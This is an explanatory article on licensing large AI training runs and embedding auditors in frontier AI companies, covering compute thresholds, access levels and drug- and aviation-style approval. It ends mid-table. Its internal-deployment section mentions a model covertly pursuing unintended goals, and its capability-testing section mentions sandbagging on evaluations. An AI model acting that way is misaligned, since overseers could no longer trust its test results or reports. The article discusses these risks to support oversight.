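# Licensing large AI training runs and embedding outside auditors in AI companies

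## What a training run, a licence and an audit are

Licensing and auditing are two ways for outsiders to oversee how an AI company builds its most capable models. Under a licensing scheme, the company needs permission from a public authority before it trains or releases a model above some threshold. The authority can refuse, attach conditions, or withdraw the permission later. In an audit, an outside body checks the company's claims or practices against a stated standard, using evidence the public does not have. Some auditors test a model remotely for a few weeks and write a report. Others, known as embedded evaluators, work inside the company for longer, with continuing access to its internal systems and staff. Licensing and auditing both concern frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

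A model passes through several stages before the public sees it, so the problems a licence or an audit can catch depend on which stage it applies to.

### The training pipeline

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Training sets their values. In pretraining, usually the largest stage, the developer feeds the model text cut into tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). The model predicts each next token, and after every batch of text an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family has 405 billion parameters, and its pretraining text contained about 15 trillion tokens, roughly half of it general knowledge,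 a quarter mathematics and reasoning, and 17% computer code.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. Post-training makes it useful to people. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, human raters or an automatic check score the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much computation as pretraining. The highest share they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Yet post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, note that reinforcement learning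 has since gained in relative importance, as has the computation a model uses while it answers.

Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. An evaluator who can test a series of checkpoints can see when an ability appeared. Because of these checkpoints, a company never has just one model. Brundage and colleagues describe portfolios of checkpoints, post-training variants, research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

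The developer's own staff normally get a new model first. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define this internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and think that some may never be released. Release is the last stage, when the developer sells access through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

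Two kinds of harm can arise before that last step, and one is theft. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve frontier models much as US regulators approve aircraft, points out that a trained model is essentially a single computer file. Anyone who copies it gets the model without paying for the training, and can run it without the public service's monitoring and filters. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier companies that have had AI research secrets stolen, and suspect many more cases.

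The other risks come from internal use, and a rule that begins at release comes too late to address them. Stix and colleagues worry most about a scenario in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while it helps to build its successors. This could happen without any customer using the model, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing. After a public release, users find faults and companies often fix them, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that internal use produces no such signals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds the risks of misuse by insiders and weak security, and calls for specific reporting on internally used models.

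### Measuring a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is a quantity of work, though people easily confuse it with the speed of a chip. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which can do 312 trillion operations a second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that rate for a week.

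There is a short formula for estimating the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) credits it to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, and *UberWeb* (2026) still treats it as standard. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two, because the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a sum. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

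Now take a model of 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, very close to the largest Llama 3:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in a since-revoked US executive order. The developer would need to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the higher threshold. Ten thousand A100s at their full rated speed would finish the original run in about 19 weeks, though real runs take longer because chips fall short of that speed. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assume, about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, computing for the original run would cost about $25 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

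The estimate is approximate. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and for these *UberWeb* sets N to the number of active parameters only. A model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, would score 3.6 × 10^24 on the same data, below both thresholds. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and the making of synthetic training data. A recital of the AI Act would have developers count this work, while Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times. The choice can determine whether a model just under a threshold crosses it, but it hardly matters for models far from one.

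Compute is useful for licensing because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The developer chooses N and D in advance, and a run costs enough to give it good reason to calculate carefully. An authority can therefore attach a duty to a model before it exists. How well compute identifies dangerous models is a separate question.

### Four instruments

Governments and companies can have an outsider review a developer's next step in several ways, and people often call all of them "oversight" or "regulation". The clearest difference between them is what the developer may do while it waits for the review.

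| Instrument | What the developer does | What it may do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tells an authority about a run or a model | Everything; there is no answer to wait for |
| Audit | Opens its evidence to an outside assessor | Everything, unless a law or contract ties a step to the result |
| Approval before release | Submits a trained model with evidence of its safety | Train, test and, unless the rule covers it, use the model internally; it may not release |
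| Licence before training | Submits a plan for the run | Prepare data, buy chips, train smaller models; it may not start the run |

Notification is the lightest of these. The authority learns where to look, but needs a separate power to act if it objects to what it finds. An audit adds a judgement to the information, but that judgement is only as good as the standard it is based on. Brundage and colleagues warn that if a company claims only to have thought about safety before deployment, confirming the claim is worth little.

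Approval before release is familiar from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results of clinical trials, and the company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. A similar rule for AI would leave a gap, because a company could use a model internally before release. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company, first among the challenges to such a scheme. Requiring a licence before training closes more of this gap, because the authority can demand protection against theft before the model exists. But the authority must then judge a plan, using forecasts of what the model will be able to do.

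The line between notification and permission can blur, usually because of deadlines. *Certified Safe* notes that a 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to deny a new drug, which amendments in 1962 extended to 180. If silence at the deadline counts as consent, an understaffed authority will in practice run a notification scheme with a delay. Conversely, a duty to notify the authority some months ahead comes close to a licence if the authority can object.

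### Three triggers

Licensing and auditing each need a rule for whom they cover. Ideally, the rule would refer to risk itself, as some aviation rules do. In the United States, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable to settle decisions in this way. Lawmakers use proxies for risk instead.

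A compute threshold covers any model whose training compute exceeds a set figure. A capability threshold depends on a tested ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. It measures the danger more directly, but someone has to test a model, or at least a checkpoint, and a weak test can miss an ability the model has. An entity threshold is based on the developer's revenue or spending rather than on a single model. Whether it applies can be determined from the company's accounts, and it can cover everything the company does, including models it never releases.

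Suppose a developer plans the run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP worked out above. A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the run from the planning stage, while a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would never cover it. A capability threshold might cover it halfway through training, when a checkpoint passes some test, or only after post-training, or not at all. An entity threshold depends on who is training the model, so it would cover a large company but might not cover a start-up training the same model.

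Brundage and colleagues define the frontier as anything with capabilities within a year of the best performance. They concede that regulators more often use compute, revenue or spending because these are easier to administer and companies can predict them. They add that a measure that works today may work less well in a year.

An authority cannot test a model before it is trained, so it must base a training licence on compute, the developer's identity, or a forecast from earlier models. It can base approval before release directly on capability tests. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for further safety measures.

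### Levels of access

An outside auditor's findings also depend on what the company lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes its vocabulary from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. This is enough to run standard test sets and to try hand-written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. But the auditor can't study the model separately from the filters around it, and will miss some rare failures because nobody can try every input. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

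White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights, the values the network computes while producing an answer, and the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result. The auditor can then search automatically for inputs that break the safeguards, study how the model produces a behaviour, or train the model a little further to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements between black-box and white-box access. One is what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor may run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. This partly addresses the company's concern about leaks.

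An auditor with complete access to one model still can't tell how the company made it or what else the company has. The auditor also needs documents, code, training data, logs and internal test results, which Casper and colleagues group as "outside-the-box" access. Brundage and colleagues add board minutes, incident reports, records of how the company allocated its computing power, interviews with staff, and a seat in meetings. The computing records matter particularly for licensing because they are one of the few places an undeclared training run might show up.

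Papers define these labels differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access but usually not the training data, whereas Brundage and colleagues include the data. Saying that an auditor had "white-box access" therefore means little without a list of what the auditor saw. The papers agree on substance more than their titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it yields evidence about the actual system. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that black-box access is useful, but they argue that it is not sufficient.

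### Why the two go together

A licensing authority starts out knowing less than the developer applying for the licence. The developer has the test results, the logs and the people who can explain them, and it wants approval. Unless the authority has its own inspectors or can rely on independent assessors with deep access, it will have to base its decision on what the developer tells it.

An auditor who finds a serious fault can tell the company and, if the contract allows, the public, but the company may keep training unless a law or agreement requires it to stop. Customers, insurers or a court may act on the finding later. Brundage and colleagues present auditing as a complement to regulation, not a replacement for it, and report that developers take part voluntarily and keep much of the leverage over the terms.

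## How well training compute marks out dangerous models

Researchers disagree about how well training compute predicts how dangerous a model is, and developers have changed how they build models since the main arguments appeared in 2024.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their case for compute thresholds on a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, a measure of their errors in predicting text. Researchers call this regular relationship a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them, and their failures also do more harm because people rely on them more.

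Training compute predicts a model's loss better than it predicts the model's abilities or the harm it could cause. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Harm also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

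Proponents of a compute threshold defend it on practical grounds, despite its flaws. Training compute is easy to calculate. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the model's design or data, although finding an undeclared run is harder. Runs that use more compute cost more, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. A developer can lower a model's score on a test without weakening the model, but using less compute with the same architecture and training algorithm produces a weaker one.

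They propose using a compute threshold only as a first filter. A company whose model crosses it would have to notify the authority, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, would have to come before the tests, but the company could drop them if the model proved harmless. Other regulators use simple filters in the same way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

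This argument supports notification more than it supports licensing. Heim and Koessler hold that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and final its consequences should be, and refusing permission to train is among the most burdensome and final. They allow stricter duties, though, where a threshold is high enough to affect only a few rich companies.

### Hooker's critique

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Sara Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models.

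She complained that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over other numbers. Later proposals have not agreed on a number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify compute limits. Those four would ban all training above levels that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Their different aims explain some of the spread, but nobody has measured a level at which danger begins.

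Hooker also points out that small models often beat large ones. On a public ranking of open models, the best scores from models with under 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has over twenty times as many parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence against relying on compute than they look, because a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as a model with 176 billion parameters trained on about 680 billion tokens. Still, Hooker attributes much of the improvement to better data and training methods, which a count of operations does not capture.

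Her argument about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, while a regulator wants to know when a model will be able to help someone build a weapon. Performance at writing code has scaled fairly predictably, but other abilities have scaled erratically, and researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models. Developers use scaling laws to plan their next run, whereas a lawmaker setting a threshold to last several years has to extrapolate much further.

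The US executive order of 2023 set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker reports that one model, xTrimoPGLM, used about six times that much compute without appearing to pose a distinctly greater risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training set. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology, where scaling laws have been little studied and specialised tools need about a hundredth as much compute as general models.

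Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribes the rules that use them. They concede that compute is a poor measure of risk, as Hooker shows, but answer that a first filter doesn't need to be a good measure. It does need to let few dangerous models through, however. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that compute meets this requirement because the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. That was a reasonable generalisation when GPT-4 was the leading model, but it has since become less reliable.

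### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding architectures and training methods that reach the same result with less computation. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor g each year, then after t years a result that once needed C₀ needs

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If efficiency triples each year, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, in two years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it will need 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24. Both amounts are below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the first is still just above a threshold of 10^25.

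The speed of this decay is uncertain. *Certified Safe* uses a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to factors of about 5.3 and 1.8 a year. Sixfold a year is slightly above that range.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
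|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2.8× | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

*FLOP needed for a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today. At the slowest rate the result is still above 10^25 after three years, and at the fastest it has fallen more than twentyfold below it.*

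Ho and colleagues based their estimate on models released up to 2023, before developers began training models heavily on reasoning, so it may be a poor guide to current rates.

One possible correction is to regulate "effective compute", which multiplies the operations in a run by the efficiency gained since some reference model. Heim and Koessler advise against it for now. An authority would have to choose a performance test to define the gain, and the developer would have to reveal its algorithmic progress. They add that a threshold should fall no faster than efficiency improves. It could fall more slowly if society gets better at defending itself, because a model of a given ability would then become less dangerous.

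Cheaper chips compound the effect. In 2024 *Certified Safe* put the cost of training a model with the capabilities implied by a 10^26 threshold at over $150 million, and forecast that it would fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. The figures come from a report by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and can be roughly reproduced from the rates that *Certified Safe* cites. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 64 over four years. If chips also double in performance per dollar every two years, the price of that compute falls by another factor of four. Together these changes reduce $150 million to about $600,000.

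Most of that hundredfold fall comes from better algorithms, so a company that still performed 10^26 operations in 2028 would pay about a quarter of the 2024 price. The forecast also rests on a guess about the capabilities involved, since no known model had crossed 10^26 operations when *Certified Safe* appeared.

These trends give the authority a reason to raise a fixed threshold, because cheaper chips bring more companies over it, but also a reason to lower it, because better algorithms let dangerous models fall below it. *Certified Safe* notes that a single data-centre chip cost around $30,000 in 2024, so an authority that kept lowering the threshold would eventually be supervising anyone with a few chips. It suggests tiers, with simple reporting at a low threshold and full certification at a higher one. This would reduce the workload, but the authority would still have to decide where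 each tier should begin.

### Distillation, post-training and use

Better algorithms spread gradually across the industry. A developer can also choose to train below a threshold, and *Training Compute Thresholds* probably understated how much the developer could gain by doing so.

In distillation, a small "student" model trains on examples or scores generated by a larger "teacher" and acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher but falls below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It adds that the Act may still cover the student, because capability tests can also bring a model within its scope. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes the general point that distillation separates a deployed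 model's abilities from the training run that produced them.

Someone still has to train the teacher model, and that training run may well cross the compute threshold. A licence for the teacher could restrict who may distil it and what safeguards the student models must have. This would work only where the teacher's developer controls access to its outputs, so it would do little about a published model that anyone can download.

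Heavy post-training raises a similar difficulty. Heim and Koessler would exclude it from the compute count, and they doubted that it could let a model skip several generations of scaling. But they suggested that regulators might set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements.

Later evidence casts doubt on that view. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. Epoch thought OpenAI had gained more by expanding post-training on a smaller model than by scaling up pretraining again, and it expected later models to use more compute again. OpenAI does not publish the figures, but if the estimate is right, a threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, the stronger model. A threshold of 10^25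 would be less affected, because estimates cited by Heim and Koessler already put GPT-4 above that level.

One response would be to count post-training compute separately. *How to Catch a GPU* includes a proposal to cap total training at 10^24 FLOP and post-training at 10^23. A separate cap stops a developer from taking a model just under the main limit and improving it indefinitely. But fine-tuning takes so little compute, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, that a developer could make many useful changes without reaching even a low cap.

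Finally, a developer can make a system solve harder problems without changing the model's weights by using more compute during inference, when people use the model. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or generate many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute-threshold regimes and found that none attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a system that reasons at length. That hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement, and the actual reduction will differ between tasks.

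*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a combined score, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. In symbols, with T for training compute, I for inference compute and weights a and b:

score = a log T + b log I

The score would reflect a model's abilities better than T alone, but the developer could not calculate it in advance. Inference compute depends on settings that the developer can change after release and that users of a downloaded model can choose. An authority could make a usage limit a condition of a licence, but it would then have to monitor the model for as long as anyone ran it.

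### How many models cross the thresholds

A threshold can miss some dangerous models and still catch more models than an authority can examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

They started from the total amount of compute available for AI. Historical data suggested it was growing 6.3-fold a year, and a separate forecast put the rate at 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, which produced a median of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that companies would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to inference, experiments and other uses.

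To estimate the number of models from total compute, they needed to know how companies divide compute between large and small runs. They based this on 296 models in an Epoch AI database, released between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, for example, models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run accounted for about 90% of all training compute in the database. They also varied the largest run's share of each year's total from 5% to 50%. They ran the calculation 1,000 times and got the following ranges.

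| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

*Cumulative number of released models: median forecast, with the 90% interval in brackets.*

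Kumar and Manning tested the method by using it to reproduce the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% interval. This is weak support because they had fitted the model to data that included those years.

Comparing the forecast with what happened next is a better test. Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and about 30 by mid-April 2025, with all six additions in the last two months of that period. Extending the pace of the whole period gives about 45 models by the end of 2025, and extending the pace of those two months gives about 55. Both totals are inside the forecast range. Two models had passed 10^26 by April, against a forecast of 3 to 11 by the end of the year. These early counts fit the forecast but are weak evidence about 2028. Later counts depend heavily on outside estimates, because companies do not always disclose their training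 compute, and some do not track the exact figure.

An authority's caseload could be larger or smaller than these totals. The database includes only notable models, which biases the medians downwards, and the forecast leaves out companies that modify someone else's model and may take on duties of their own. But some of the models will never reach the market of the country that sets the rule. If an authority had to license every new model above 10^25 FLOP, it would make about 48 decisions in 2028 under the median forecast, or nearly one a week.

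### A threshold that moves with the largest model

One fix is to define the threshold relative to the largest model trained so far, which Kumar and Manning call a frontier-connected threshold. In their example, a regulator would cover any model trained over the next three months with at least a tenth of the training compute of the current largest. The median forecast is that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35.

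The rising threshold keeps the caseload manageable, but it also exempts runs that would once have been covered. If the largest existing model used 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25 and would cover the run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from the previous section. Once another company trains a model with 5 × 10^26, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^25 and an identical run is exempt, though it is just as dangerous. A moving threshold suits risks from abilities nobody has seen before, but it works poorly for a risk such as help with biological weapons, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for that ability while the threshold rises. It also relies on the largest model being the most capable, which Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 calls into question.

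Hooker prefers a percentile. Each year a regulator would examine the top 5% to 10% of models on an index that combines compute with other measures of risk, ranking specialised models separately. She compares this to the EU's poverty threshold, which is 60% of median income and so rises with wages. Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer on her essay, likewise recommends dynamic thresholds, along with clearer rules for counting operations. A percentile gives the regulator a predictable number of models to examine. But a developer can't know before training how its model will rank against others that don't exist yet, so a percentile works better for choosing which models to audit than for deciding who needs a training licence.

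### Capability tests as a second stage

Heim and Koessler would use training compute as a first filter and then test the models it selects. The tests would keep large but harmless models from being restricted unnecessarily, and would give a better basis for costly decisions than compute alone.

The tests also have problems. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's answers considerably, and a company can choose tests that its model will pass. A model can also deliberately underperform, or its developer can make it do so, which researchers call sandbagging. Regulators often lacked the access and expertise needed for outside verification in 2024, when Heim and Koessler were writing. This is one reason for placing auditors inside companies.

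A second stage of testing also can't catch dangerous models that the compute threshold missed. If a model distilled from a larger one falls below the threshold, nobody has to test it, however dangerous it is. The authority could set the threshold very low and rely on the tests to clear most models, but it would then need many more testers.

### Regulating the company

Both of these fixes still target individual models. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published a proposal by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan to regulate companies instead. A company would be covered if, for example, its annual spending on AI research and development passed a set threshold.

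The general argument for entity thresholds follows from the ways compute thresholds fail. A company can move effort from pretraining to post-training, or distil one model into another, without changing its total spending much. Many of the duties regulators want to impose, such as guarding weights, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, concern how the company operates rather than any one model. Embedded auditors also work at the company level.

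The weakness of a spending threshold is that it measures a developer's size, and the cost of a given capability is falling. If the forecast in *Certified Safe* is even roughly right, a company with a budget of a few million dollars will be able to match the models that only the largest developers could build in 2024, but the threshold would not cover it. A large company that trains only modest models might also come under rules it doesn't need. Entity thresholds therefore work best for risks that appear first at the richest developers.

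They also leave a gap for licensing, because a regulator can tell from a company's accounts that it is a frontier developer, but not which of its hundreds of training runs needs a licensing decision.

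## Licensing and approval schemes proposed by researchers and companies

Licensing entered the US debate in the spring of 2023, when people who build or study AI asked the Senate for it. In April, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told senators that the country needed a licensing regime, with security guarantees before companies deployed their models. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. In written answers quoted in *Certified Safe*, he compared this to licensing in other high-risk fields and supported risk assessments before deployment.

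Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gave licensing a smaller role. It proposed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. The options for securing compliance included requiring licences and giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers. On this view, an agency needs standards before it can sensibly decide licence applications, and few standards existed in 2023.

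### One application from start to finish

In 2024, *Certified Safe* turned the idea into a detailed procedure, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration within the Department of Energy would run the five-phase process, and the developer would have to pass an agency check at the end of each phase before going on.

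Suppose a company plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It consults the agency informally while it designs the model, then reports how much compute it expects to use for pretraining and fine-tuning together. The run needs approval because it exceeds the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from the first section would normally not need approval, although the agency could require it for a smaller model with an unusual design. For the larger run, the agency appoints a board of its own officials and inspectors, along with independent machine-learning experts, to judge the company's documents from then on.

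Next the company applies for authority to train. It describes the architecture, the data and the intended uses, gives a schedule with the number of operations for each stage of training, and shows that its data centres can resist theft. It also forecasts how well the model will perform at a series of checkpoints, with a margin of error for each, and explains its reasoning. The board uses this forecast to decide how much protection the run needs. The company pays for unnecessary security if it overestimates the model's ability, and risks a halt later if it underestimates it. The safety measures must also handle a model somewhat more capable than the forecast.

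Once training begins, the company tests the checkpoints and compares the results with its forecast. If the results fall outside the margin, the company has to revise the forecast and may have to tighten security. The board can pause the run in extreme cases, for example if the model matches the best existing models with only a third of its training complete.

While the model trains, the agency also leads work with the company on a "certification basis", a list of requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. In aviation, these requirements can be exact. For example, a two-engine airliner that has climbed 400 feet after take-off must still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. The FAA added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380, whose design had features the standard rules did not cover.

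After training, the company runs the experiments and uses the results to argue that the model meets the requirements on the list. The agency has white-box access and can repeat a sample of the experiments without telling the company which ones, as well as run its own private tests. If the model fails a requirement, the company can offer more evidence, change the model or ask for permission to use it more narrowly. Changing the model means repeating many of the tests, so narrowing the use will often require less work. The final certificate lists the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal. Internal deployment counts as a use, so the company needs certification for that too.

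After release, the agency keeps inspecting the company, collects incident reports, and works with the company to retest the model as people find new ways to draw out its abilities. It can fine the company, or suspend or revoke the certificate. As a precedent in aviation, the FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in January 2024 pending inspections. Revocation would work much the same way for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it could not bring back weights that people have already downloaded.

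*Certified Safe* accepts that a first version of the scheme might require approval only before release and add the training licence once models become more attractive to thieves. Its case for licensing training therefore depends heavily on security. If a developer could already protect its weights well, the forecast and the power to pause would be much of what the training licence adds.

### The comparison with drug approval

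Drug regulation is the other common model. In 1937 the American firm S.E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who studies the US drug regulator, the FDA, and Carson Ezell consider whether the agency's approach could work for frontier models. *Certified Safe* draws two arguments for the approach from their paper. First, a company that expects a strict regulator will test more than it would by choice. Second, a drug company earns most from its newest products, so it has good reason to behave well toward the agency that will judge the next one. Frontier developers depend on new products at least as much,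 because rivals overtake each model within a year or so.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says that much of what people know about how drugs work comes from research that companies had to do to get their drugs approved for sale. The institute thinks approval would also give AI companies a stronger motive to comply than fines, which rich technology companies treat as a yearly expense. But it presents the FDA as a source of lessons, not as a plan for regulating AI, and the comparison fails in several respects.

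A drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before approval, which together can take as long as a decade, and the FDA has a century of data on what drugs do to the body. Agencies have no comparable, agreed trial for establishing that a language model is safe. Carpenter and Ezell describe AI's fit with a system built on "large samples and well-defined risks" as "inapposite". In January, the AI Now Institute (2024) had concluded that approval translates best to particular applications, such as a product for one defined purpose. It doubted that anyone could list the possible harms in advance for a general model used in many products, and suggested financial regulation as a better guide because it deals with risks to a whole system.

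Unlike a drug, a model also changes after approval. Its developer may fine-tune it to fix a fault, and outsiders may build software around it that makes it more capable without changing the weights. *Certified Safe* would have the developer report the fine-tuning and repeat some tests while the model stays in use. This is a reasonable compromise, but the public may be using a version that nobody has fully tested.

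The last difference is that an AI developer can profit from a model before selling it, by having it write code or help with research. A drug company makes its money by selling the drug, so an agency that controls sales also controls whether the company profits. *Certified Safe* would forbid using a model inside the company without a certificate, and its main remedy for secret use is to protect employees who report violations. The FDA is still a useful precedent for giving regulators access to companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper on FDA-style oversight of general AI models, notes that the agency can inspect a drug company's data, processes and systems at will.

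### A power to block release

In July 2024 the AI Now Institute called any kind of enforcement before release "a distant prospect" in the United States. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier developer Anthropic, called for such enforcement in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic had earlier supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety practices because, Amodei explains, nobody could tell in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. He thought a fixed list of requirements would waste effort on minor matters and miss the serious ones. The cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that it was time for binding rules.

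He now wants a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up any of the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private evaluator that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests show unacceptable risk, the government should be able to block or reverse the release. His proposal, like the one in *Certified Safe*, is modelled on the FAA, but it would not require companies to get permission before training a model.

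Anthropic (2026) published a framework with the essay that fills in the details, and the differences from a licensing scheme are considerable.

| | *Certified Safe* | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
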